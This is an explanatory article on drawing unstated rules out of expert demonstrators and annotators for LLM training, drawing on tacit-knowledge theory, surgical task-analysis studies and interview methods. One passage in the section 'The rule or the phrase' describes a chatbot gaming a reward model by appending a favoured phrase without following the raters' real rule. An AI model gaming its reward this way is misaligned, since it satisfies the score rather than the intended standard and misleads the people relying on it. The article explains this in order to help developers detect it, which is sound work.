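# Eliciting the unwritten rules behind expert demonstrations and annotator ratings, and checking whether a model has learned them

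## What annotators and experts leave unsaid, and why it matters for training

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from people who show them how to do a task or judge their attempts at it. These people follow rules that their instructions don't include. A nurse writing sample answers for patients may always put the warning signs before the reassurance. A rater may mark one of two correct answers as better but struggle to say why. Elicitation is any procedure for getting such knowledge out of people by asking them, observing them or analysing what they did. This was already difficult before language models existed. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018) recount in *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* that engineers who tried to codify expertise as rules for knowledge-based systems found it at least as hard to draw the knowledge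 out of the experts as to write the rules.

### How human judgments train a model

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) begins the training sequence with instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations, and then turns to reward models. To build a reward model, developers show annotators (people who label, rate or compare outputs) two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. From many of these records, called preference pairs, the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and developers then use its scores to train the chatbot. The textbook's online version, the RLHF Book, describes this stage as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

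Developers can also put the standard in writing as a rubric, a list of criteria that are sometimes weighted. An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs, usually against a rubric. For some tasks, outputs are scored by a verifier, a program that checks them mechanically. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), developers now improve models mainly through written criteria and verifiers. A rubric leaves out any rule that nobody wrote down. A reward model may still capture such a rule, but no one can read off in what form.

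Suppose raters compare answers to questions about medicines, such as what to take for a headache. They prefer answers that ask what other medicines the person takes before naming a remedy, though no guideline requires this. Those answers usually also contain the phrase "ask your pharmacist", which doesn't affect the raters' choices. The phrase is a visible correlate, an easily detected feature that accompanies the rule in the data but is not the rule. A developer who wants a model to advise people safely needs to find out what rule the raters follow and whether the model has learned that rule or the phrase.

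### Knowing more than one can tell

The simplest way to find the raters' rule is to ask them. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the term "tacit knowledge" famous, gave the classic reason to doubt that this will work: "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge here means what a person uses in acting or judging but has not put into words, and sometimes cannot.

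Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from physical skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. People recognise a face or a mood in the same way, and doctors learn at the bedside to recognise a disease that they could not have identified from the textbook's list of symptoms. Polanyi argued that in each case the person attends to a whole, such as the face or the illness, while relying on particulars that she does not attend to in themselves. Turning attention to the particulars disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. If the same holds for judging text, a rater who has to explain each choice while making it may judge differently.

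Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. For an interviewer, a wrong explanation like this is worse than none, because it describes a different rule from the one the person follows. A pharmacy rater could likewise say she liked "ask your pharmacist" when her ratings followed some other rule.

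*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical paper, points out that Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether tacit knowledge can never be put into words, or only can't be at a particular moment or all at once. Polanyi's own remarks favour one of the weaker readings in many cases. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and saw no contradiction, because the performer had the skill before anyone analysed it. He also distinguished tacit from unconscious knowledge. A skier is intensely aware of controlling her body but still could not state the principles that keep her upright.

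Someone else may be able to work out what an expert cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used LLMs to put into words the knowledge implicit in experts' behaviour. The resulting text improved decisions and narrowed the gap in scores between novices and experts, and did both better than the experts' own explanations. This is good evidence that the text is useful, but weaker evidence that it states the rule the experts were using, because advice can help a novice without describing how an expert decides.

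### Untold, or hard to tell

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied how scientists learn techniques from one another since the 1970s, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride in traffic. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, calls the relational kind "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". All three kinds look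 the same to a person who lacks the knowledge, and they mostly occur together, so an interviewer cannot tell from a failed interview which kind was involved.

A case from physics shows how much can depend on knowledge that could be passed on but hasn't been. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of the Q of a sapphire crystal, a number that describes how slowly vibrations in it die away. A Moscow group had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸, but for about twenty years nobody elsewhere measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. A group from Glasgow visited Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in the Glasgow laboratory. During his second visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

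The Glasgow physicists learned three things they had been missing: to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to make exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum (which halved a pumping time of two and a half hours), and to keep varying the set-up for days before believing a disappointing result. Anyone could have written these things in a letter. A published diagram even showed the short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic drawing. Neither side knew that the other needed to discuss it.

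In an older case of Collins's, scientists building an early type of gas laser copied existing designs and so made a certain electrical lead as short as it needed to be, without knowing that its length mattered. Collins treats this as tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, and that the right length came from copying. The objection also applies to ratings, where a regularity in what annotators prefer may be a habit that one rater picked up from another and that no rater would defend as a standard if someone pointed it out.

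Some shared judgment does seem hard to put into words, at least with present methods. Spangher and colleagues assembled 317 million real-world verdicts, including code merges, paper acceptances, prizes and reader votes, on 2.8 million texts from seven fields. They compared how well three kinds of model predicted these verdicts. The first used only programs that check the text, the second added written criteria scored by an LLM, and the third was trained directly on the texts and verdicts. Programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

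Spangher and colleagues allowed for criteria they might have missed by searching repeatedly and using the rate at which new criteria still turned up to estimate the value of those not yet found. They also tried to remove spurious signals that would inflate the directly trained model's performance. A gap remained in every field, and it tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect from Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The researchers do not call the gap tacit knowledge, saying only that they have ruled out competing explanations. They also found that the more weight a preference model gave to stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost, and that the reverse did not hold.

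### Unknown knowns

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, studies the same problem from the asker's side. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues credit Gervasi and colleagues with adding the unknown known, which is something a customer knows but doesn't tell the analyst. Sporsem and colleagues add that customers usually leave it out unintentionally.

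*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes a practice interview with an art historian who wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialised photo libraries, but did not think this worth mentioning. The analyst assumed the pictures were digital and learned otherwise only after asking which file format the libraries used.

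Behind the four classes lies a framework, also from Gervasi and colleagues, that asks four things about any piece of information. It is *expressible* if the person who holds it could put it into words, and *articulated* if that person has done so. It is *accessible* to someone who can use it in reasoning or acting, and *relevant* if it matters to the project. Ferrari and colleagues use these properties to define a tacit item *k\** that a customer *c* fails to convey to an analyst *a*:

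$$\text{tacit}(k^*) = \text{relevant}(k^*) \wedge \text{accessible}_c(k^*) \wedge \neg\,\text{expressible}_c(k^*) \wedge \text{articulated}_c(k) \wedge \neg\,\text{accessible}_a(k^*)$$

In words, the customer can use *k\** but cannot express it properly and says something related, *k*, instead, so the analyst does not learn *k\**. In the pharmacy example, the rater is the customer and the guideline writer is the analyst. The rater acts on "ask about other medicines first" (*k\**) but says "this one feels safer" (*k*), and the guideline writer records "answers should be safe".

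The formula for an unknown known is narrower than the label. Ferrari and colleagues describe an unknown known as something the customer "can in principle express", as the art historian plainly could, but the formula requires that the customer cannot express it adequately. Collins draws the same distinction between the untold and the hard to tell. In practice, the four properties are most useful for locating a failure. If the information is expressible but not articulated, the elicitor needs to ask a better question. If the rater has articulated it but the guideline's author still lacks access to it, the two have misunderstood each other. The elicitor needs something other than talk only when the rater cannot express the information adequately.

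### Why a rule goes unstated, and what to do about it

The reasons for silence can overlap in one person, but they call for different responses. The middle column below continues the invented example.

| Why the rule goes unstated | How this might look among the pharmacy raters | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| It seems obvious | All of them have worked behind a counter where everyone asks about other medicines first | Let an outsider ask naive questions, or show an answer that breaks the rule |
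| Nobody asked | The rating form has boxes for accuracy and tone only | Ask open-ended questions about what else mattered |
| It has become automatic | A rater sees at a glance that an answer is careless and no longer notices what gave it away | Watch her judge real cases and ask about particular choices |
| It cannot be put into words | A rater can tell a sincere question from a perfunctory one but cannot define the difference | Collect contrasting examples, infer what she responds to, and leave the remainder to human judgment |
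| She withholds it deliberately | A rater thinks the official guideline is wrong and quietly applies her own | Make it safe to say so, and compare her ratings with the guideline |

Researchers who study teaching call automatic judgment the "expert blind spot". *BC Protocol* (2026), a method for getting experts to spell out their reasoning as training data, describes how experience compresses step-by-step reasoning into recognition, so that an expert asked to explain can offer only the conclusion. Watching experts work can recover some of what they leave out. At DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then tested designs with them every few months. Sporsem and colleagues afterwards spent more than 80 hours following surveyors through tanks and up cranes. They saw surveyors rely on gut feeling and phone their colleagues instead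 of using the chat function the developers had designed for the purpose. They also noticed that surveyors simplified their work when they talked about it. The study covered seven surveyors at one firm, so it shows what observation can add but provides little evidence of how often it is worth the effort.

Fewer methods work for knowledge that experts cannot put into words. Sutcliffe and colleagues think card sorting, in which experts group cards showing concepts from their field, can help when experts are holding back, were asked the wrong question or undervalue what they know. When experts cannot easily express their knowledge, they say, neither card sorting nor the other standard techniques are guaranteed to work, and they recommend skilled observers who can probe why an expert acted as she did. Collins adds that pointing at an example sometimes conveys what a description cannot, and that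 people can acquire other abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Training on demonstrations resembles an apprenticeship in that a model may learn a rule nobody has stated, but it may equally learn the expert's irrelevant habits.

Matching remedies to the reasons things go unsaid is sensible, but the support for it comes more from argument and case reports than from controlled comparison. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, rate open-ended interview questions and observation as more promising for unknown knowns than workshops or prototypes, but concede that discovery by observation depends partly on luck. However, a review that Sutcliffe and colleagues cite found, on limited evidence, that no technique was better than the semi-structured interview. Gacitua, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit*, noted that many projects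 did not use the techniques that existed for exposing tacit knowledge.

### The rule or the phrase

Suppose the pharmacy raters have now told the developer that they want the question about other medicines asked first. The model's training data have not changed. If every preferred answer in those data contains both the question and "ask your pharmacist", and every rejected answer contains neither, a reward model that responds only to the phrase will predict the ratings as well as one that recognises the question. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help the developer tell the two models apart.

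In the example, the question about other medicines and the phrase "ask your pharmacist" usually appear together, but not always, so a few pairs can distinguish them. But the phrase is easier to detect because it is the same three words each time, while the question can be worded in countless ways. A chatbot trained against a reward model that favors the phrase could raise its score easily by naming a remedy at once and adding "ask your pharmacist" at the end, which is the answer the raters were trying to mark down.

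Reward models do make this sort of mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs embodying opposite preferences tended to learn spurious correlations such as text format. Writing out the preference behind each pair in advance helped the developers keep conflicting pairs apart and avoid the problem. This is an observation from initial experiments, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common the error is. It also suggests that eliciting the rule can improve the training data as well as the developer's understanding.

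Eliciting the rule also makes a test possible. To tell the two reward models apart, the developer needs a pair of answers, one with a question about other medicines but without the phrase, and one with the phrase but no such question. A developer who still believed the raters simply liked "safe" answers would have no reason to write that pair.

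## How much is missed when experts are simply asked

When a developer asks a rater what rule she follows, she may leave things out or give a reason that played no part in her choice. Studies of surgeons who teach have measured how much experts leave out, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people get their own reasons wrong.

### Surgeons describing an operation

In a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation, a surgeon cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and inserts a breathing tube. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation at the University of Southern California. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods for identifying the decisions behind skilled work as well as the visible actions. Each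 expert first described the operation unprompted, known as free recall, and then responded to the interviewer's prompts.

To count omissions, the researchers took three more surgeons through a cognitive task analysis and drew up a "gold standard" list of the 46 steps a complete description would contain (14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions). Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe making such a list for the same operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, sent each one a write-up to correct, merged the corrected write-ups and sent the merged version round for revision.

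While teaching, the three experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just mentioning it, only 13% of the time. In the interviews they described 20 of the 46 steps (44%) unprompted and 31 (66%) with prompting. Structured questions therefore recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps, and 15 were still missing. The figure for decisions is the highest, but with five decisions and three surgeons it represents only about eleven omissions in fifteen chances.

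The researchers attribute the omissions to steps having become automatic, but that may be only part of the explanation. Campbell and colleagues point out that even expert surgeons don't perform a cricothyrotomy often, so some of the gaps could be ordinary forgetting. Teachers also leave things out to avoid overwhelming beginners, but the experts described fewer than half the steps in the interview too, when they weren't teaching a beginner.

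In an earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) tried harder to rule out deliberate simplification. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them what they might have missed. The surgeons still described only 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points on the final list. They mentioned 46% to 61% of the essential steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%. One decision on the list was how hard the surgeon can push the scope without causing harm, which a learner could hardly work out alone.

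Neither study had an independent record of what a complete description should contain. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard for colonoscopy, so they built their own list of steps from later interviews with the same three surgeons. The true share of omissions may be higher than reported, because the list leaves out any step that nobody mentioned in any interview. It may also be lower, because a merged list can include one surgeon's habits, which are then counted as omissions for a surgeon who works differently.

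Teaching from the fuller list seems to help. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the interviews. The group taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, and the other group scored 15.14. But the researchers derived the scoring checklist from the same interviews, which favoured the group that had learned from them. The groups also did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

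### Where the 70% figure comes from

Writers on training often give a single figure for how much experts leave out. The notice for a workshop by Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011), *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, states that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task, but gives no source. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* gives a matching figure for clinicians, who when teaching can recall roughly 30% of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them.

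One likely origin is a study of an emergency procedure for inserting a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked four trauma surgeons to describe the procedure from memory and five to describe it with instruments and visual aids available. They gave a tenth surgeon a structured interview, using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh approved the resulting account. Surgeons working without the structured interview left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2008 technical report, apparently an earlier version of the same work, for the claim that experts omit a good deal.

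| Study and procedure | Surgeons describing it unprompted | Where the complete list came from | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues, colonoscopy | 3 | Later interviews with the same surgeons | 57%, 62% and 75% |
| Clark and colleagues, artery shunt | 9, five of them with instruments and visual aids | One surgeon's structured interview, approved by another | Nearly 70% |
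| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, cricothyrotomy | 3 | Structured interviews, with three further surgeons recruited for the purpose | 73% on average |

The three results agree well, but they come from at most fifteen surgeons and three procedures, and the research teams overlapped. Sullivan and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Chao and Salvendy of diagnosis, debugging and interpretation, so the evidence that experts omit a lot is not limited to surgery, though the 70% figure is based mostly on it. None of these studies asked anyone to explain a rating, and a person who compares two short texts may have fewer decisions to forget than one who operates. The pharmacy developer can expect her raters to leave out a good deal, but she has no grounds for expecting any particular percentage.

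### Reasons that people work out afterwards

A colleague may notice when a surgeon skips a step, but a false reason is harder to catch because it sounds like an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked to explain a choice, people infer a plausible cause from their general ideas about what leads people to make such choices, and report it. The explanation may well be right, but if so, it is because those general ideas are right.

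In one experiment, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best quality. People tended to choose pairs further to the right, and they picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

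The stocking experiment can be read another way. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might tend to pass over the first things they see in favour of later ones. If so, the order in which people examined the stockings drove the choice, and a shopper who denied that position mattered was asked about something she had never considered. Because the stockings were identical, shoppers also had no good reason to give for their choice, so asking for one almost forced them to invent it. A rater comparing two different answers about headache remedies is better placed to give a real reason, because the answers differ.

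Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that is closer to what raters do. Participants read a woman's job application, rated her on several traits and said how particular facts about her, such as her having spilled coffee at the interview, had affected each rating. The experimenters varied these facts between participants to work out their actual effects. They also asked people who had not seen the file to guess how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The participants' explanations closely matched the outsiders' guesses, and for most traits had little to do with the actual effects. The exception was intelligence, where both groups were about right.

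This is better evidence that people infer their reasons, since those who had made the judgments knew little more about the reasons than those who had not. It also means that agreement between raters only weakly confirms an explanation. If five pharmacy raters all say they prefer answers that sound caring, they may share a theory about good advice rather than a rule they follow.

Psychologists still disagree about how far the conclusion extends, and Newell and Shanks (2014) review the claims critically in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The experiments show that people can be sincere, confident and wrong about their reasons, but they don't measure how often this happens among experts judging work in their own field.

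### Reports made during the task

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), and later at book length, that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. On their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and someone who thinks aloud while working reports it before it fades. Having to turn an image into words may slow her down, but it should not change the course of her thinking.

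A later report is less dependable because she has to retrieve what she was thinking, and she may retrieve only some of it or confuse one occasion with another. Retrieval works best straight after a short task. The worst questions ask about something she never attended to, such as why she did something or what she generally does, so she can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson had collected came from questions like these. They also warned against asking people to explain themselves while they work, since that adds a second task and can change how they do the first, a problem Polanyi's batsman also had.

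So the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Both would distrust a rater's explanation, given days later, of why she preferred an answer. Ericsson and Simon would put more trust in what she says while reading it, such as "it hasn't asked what else he's taking". She is then reporting something she noticed, although she might have preferred the answer for another reason.

Their reply does little to show that experts' reports are complete, however. An expert may not attend to a step that has become automatic, and then she can't report it even while performing it. Sullivan's surgeons talked during the procedure and still left out more than half of the decision points. They were teaching rather than simply voicing their thoughts, so the study isn't a clean test of the theory, but it does suggest that having experts report as they work isn't enough to recover everything.

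### Nine experts and their stated criteria

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tried giving a language model experts' own descriptions of their standards. The experts were three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry. They had scored business proposals, generated from patents, on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each quality, and their reasons for the scores they would give certain example proposals.

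The researchers then tried to make a model score proposals as each expert had. They used AlphaEdit, a technique that changes selected parts of a model's weights and is meant to leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Each edit used a few of the expert's scored examples. In one version the researchers added only the expert's background, in another the background and stated criteria, and in a third the explanations of the example scores as well. They tested the edited models on proposals not used in the editing and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

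With background alone, the models matched the experts between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and raised one by two percentage points. Most of the drops were under five points, but one expert's match rate fell from about 32% to 18%. When the explanations were added as well, the average match rate was about five points lower than with background alone.

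Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can put only part of their judgment into words, and that criteria written down later may be rationalisations. Both ideas fit the older research, but the seven-of-nine pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the criteria made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The test sets averaged about 49 proposals per expert, so a fall of two or three points for any one person could easily be noise.

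The model is also poorly suited to testing whether the criteria were accurate. It was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was small and dated by late 2026. Even after editing with background alone, it missed the expert's score by two or more points 42% of the time. For innovativeness, the unedited model matched experts on about 1% of proposals. Guessing on a five-point scale would match far more often, so the model was probably scoring in a consistently different range from the experts. Even an accurate expert account of what counts as innovative might not fix that.

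Researchers developed model editing mostly to change facts, such as which city a building is in, so it may handle a paragraph of scoring advice badly. The experiment did not try the more obvious test of putting each expert's criteria in a capable model's prompt. Spangher and colleagues found the written criteria that worked well for them by searching for whatever predicted the verdicts, not by asking the judges. Written criteria can be useful in general even if a particular expert's account of her own is unreliable.

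Exact matching is also a harsh standard. When the experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, although they never moved by more than one point. A model that matched an expert as often as she matched herself would therefore look like a failure on this measure. The timing of the questionnaire is another problem, because an expert whose standard had shifted since she scored the proposals could describe her present standard accurately and still mislead a model that has to reproduce her old scores.

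Lin and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to assume that stated criteria will help, but it is weak evidence that these experts wrongly described how they score. A better test would be to ask experts for their criteria before or during scoring, give the criteria to a stronger model, and check whether the model predicts new scores more accurately with them than without them.

### Which statements to trust

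Experts' reports deserve the most trust when they describe what the expert noticed in a particular case, either while judging it or just afterwards. If a pharmacy rater says that an answer didn't include a question about other medicines, the developer can check this by reading the answer. Another expert can also confirm a description of concrete actions by watching them. Both kinds of report are probably incomplete.

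A rater's statements about causes and weights need checking against her behaviour. When she says that she preferred an answer because it was safer, or that accuracy counts twice as much as tone, she is claiming that a pattern holds across many judgments, and she may never have observed that pattern. The developer can test the claim on her future judgments, or fit a statistical model to her ratings and compare its weights with the ones she stated. General rules need the same checks, especially if she wrote them down weeks after rating. A rule such as "I always mark down answers that skip the question" can be tested because it predicts how she will rate the next such answer.

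When people don't mention a factor, or deny that it affects them, a developer learns very little about whether it does. The surgeons didn't mention decisions that they made in every operation, and the shoppers denied an influence that was plain in their choices. A rater who says that the phrase "ask your pharmacist" makes no difference to her may be right, but the developer needs to show her the same answer with and without it to find out.

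An expert is the authority on which rules she endorses. Suppose her ratings favour longer answers, but when shown this she says that length shouldn't count. Her statement describes her past ratings poorly, but it may be a better guide than the ratings are to what the developer should train the model to do.

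## Interviewing experts about real cases

In the 1980s companies and laboratories built expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists. Specialists struggled to list their rules, so getting the rules was often harder than programming them. Developers called the resulting delay the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Chan and Benbasat (1991), in *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, followed three such projects and called getting knowledge out of experts a "widely acknowledged problem". Psychologists working for the US Army and Navy developed interviews that start from a particular case. The interviewer might first ask a fire officer "What did you see when you arrived?" and ask "How do you decide when to pull people out?" only later, if at all.

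An interviewer should read about the field first. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives the example of a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, in which asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have wasted the expert's time. Reading the manuals also makes it easier to notice a rule that they leave out. A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she judged fog by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots wouldn't take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that a formal operating procedure would hardly allow such a rule.

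The choice of expert also matters. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that rank and years of service don't always match skill, and that the best performers may be too busy or too reserved to take part.

### The critical decision method

Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. On their account, a commander under time pressure usually recognises what kind of fire he is facing, thinks of one workable action rather than comparing several and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out before he gives the order. The interview therefore concentrates on what he noticed and what he took it to mean.

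The interviewer and the expert begin by choosing an incident. Klein and MacGregor look for one from the past three months or so in which someone with less experience might have failed. They also look for mistakes, because these show how the expert was using his knowledge. They found that people seemed to remember such incidents well even after a year, partly because they had thought about and discussed them since. But a story can also become neater each time someone tells it.

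The interviewer then goes through the incident several times:

1. The expert tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear up a point. This sets the interviewer up as a listener and brings out what the expert himself thinks is important.
2. Together they build a timeline of what happened, what the expert could see or hear, and what he did. A sketch map often helps. They mark the decision points, the moments when somebody could have acted differently.
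3. The interviewer stops at each decision point and asks what the expert noticed, what he thought was going on, what he was trying to achieve and whether that goal had changed. Other questions cover the options available, any earlier case that came to mind and any information he wished he'd had.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. What would have happened if he hadn't acted? What would a less experienced officer have done?

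One commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after fire burned through its supports. A general question about crowd control might never have brought up billboards. The method is good at finding rules like this one, which tie an action to a cue that others might overlook. It is less good at finding what the expert does in every case, because neither the expert nor the interviewer thinks to mention it, and it cannot recover cues that the expert responded to without noticing.

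Militello (2026) says in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that exploring one incident can take up to two hours and that interviewers need practice. Beginners struggle to elicit a suitable incident, and they can end up with a jumbled account if they start probing before the timeline is clear. Analysis takes further time, and Klein and MacGregor admit that theirs was "largely inferential". There is no standard number of experts to interview. The surgical lists described earlier came from interviews with one to six surgeons.

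Militello cites two studies in support of the method. In one, people described their incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. In the other, nurses who had not been interviewed judged the findings from other nurses' interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. Some of those findings were missing from existing training materials. The first study shows that the accounts are stable, but a person can repeat a mistaken account consistently. The nurses' approval is more useful to a developer, but it shows only that the findings are sound nursing practice, not that the interviewed nurses had acted on them.

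### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, the person talks while doing the task. Most of the rules for running one come from Ericsson and Simon's work on verbal reports. The instruction to an annotator might be: "From the moment you see the two answers, say whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to explain it to me." She first practises on a multiplication problem such as 24 × 36, then on a pair of answers that won't count.

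The interviewer sits out of the expert's line of sight and records her voice and the screen. If the expert is silent for about fifteen seconds, the interviewer says only "keep talking". The interviewer saves questions such as "Why did you say that?" until the expert has finished the pair.

Afterwards an analyst divides the transcript into short segments of one idea each and gives every segment a code. For ratings, the first set of codes might be reading, noticing something present, noticing something absent, comparing the answers and deciding. The analyst tries the codes on a few transcripts, revises them, and applies them to the rest. A second person should code a share of the segments without seeing the codes the analyst assigned.

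Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, used this kind of check on interview material. Two coders independently coded 30% of the material and agreed 74% of the time, then divided the remaining material between them. The researchers note that there is no fixed standard for agreement, though people generally accept anything above 70%. A simple percentage can overstate the coders' reliability if most segments fall under one code, because they would then often agree by chance.

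Comparing the codes with the final ratings can suggest a rule. An analyst might find that a rater remarked on a missing dose in eight of the ten answers she rejected, and that she often stopped reading at that point. Thinking aloud works well for finding what people check and in what order. It reveals little when a rater chooses within two seconds, and people can leave out steps that have become automatic, as Sullivan's surgeons did. It also covers only the cases that come up, so a rule for rare questions may never appear.

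A rater who takes two or three minutes over each pair will get through 20 to 30 in an hour. Software can produce most of the transcript, but correcting and coding it may take several hours for each hour recorded. Three to five raters would be a sensible start, and the analyst can add more if the last one still mentions things that none of the others did.

### Applied cognitive task analysis

The US Navy wanted its course designers to capture experts' judgment, but the designers lacked both the time and the training to use the critical decision method. Militello and colleagues developed a less demanding set of three interviews for them, called applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA).

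The first interview produces a *task diagram*. The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which ones need the most judgment. This takes 20 minutes or less, and the interviewer uses the diagram to decide where to spend the remaining time. A pharmacy rater might list four steps (reading the question, checking the facts, looking for risks and choosing an answer) and say that looking for risks needs the most judgment.

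The second is the *knowledge audit*, designed to fit into an hour. The interviewer asks for examples of several kinds of skill, such as noticing what a novice would miss, spotting that something is wrong, or departing from the standard procedure when it wouldn't work. After each example, the interviewer asks which cues the expert used and why a novice would find the situation hard. Firefighters, for example, said that when they search for people in a burning building, both partners stop, hold their breath and listen, because a novice can mistake his own breathing for a victim's.

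In the third, the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a challenging scenario and names its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what is going on, what the expert would do, what information led to that view, whether there is another way to read the situation, and what mistakes a beginner would make. The scenario can be written, and several experts can work through the same one. This is the easiest part to adapt for annotators, because a pair of answers is already a scenario and every rater can see it exactly as it first appeared.

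The interviewer then merges everything into a table that lists each difficult judgment, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. The table is broader but less detailed than the result of one critical decision interview, and it depends heavily on which kinds of skill the interviewer asks about.

Militello and colleagues tested ACTA with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the experts' fields. The experts were fire commanders and naval electronic warfare technicians, who identify threats from radar and other signals. Eleven students attended a six-hour workshop on ACTA's three interviews, while the other twelve prepared their own questions. Each student led one interview and watched another, with three hours allotted for each, and then had four hours to turn the notes into training materials.

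In the ACTA group, 93% of the listed items concerned judgment or another mental skill rather than plain facts or actions. A specialist rated 92% of the group's learning objectives for firefighting as accurate, but the figure for electronic warfare was only 54%. The researchers blame the technical vocabulary, since the specialists could sometimes tell what a student meant despite the wrong wording. But the two electronic warfare specialists agreed with each other on accuracy only 68% of the time. They had served on different types of ship, where the job may be very different.

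The students who wrote their own questions did about as well, so the high percentages are not evidence that the ACTA questions work better than others. But the study could easily have missed a real advantage, because each group had only five or six students per field and results varied widely between students. The comparison group had also attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis, so its members already knew to ask experts about their thinking. Perhaps an interviewer needs little more than that knowledge and three hours with an expert.

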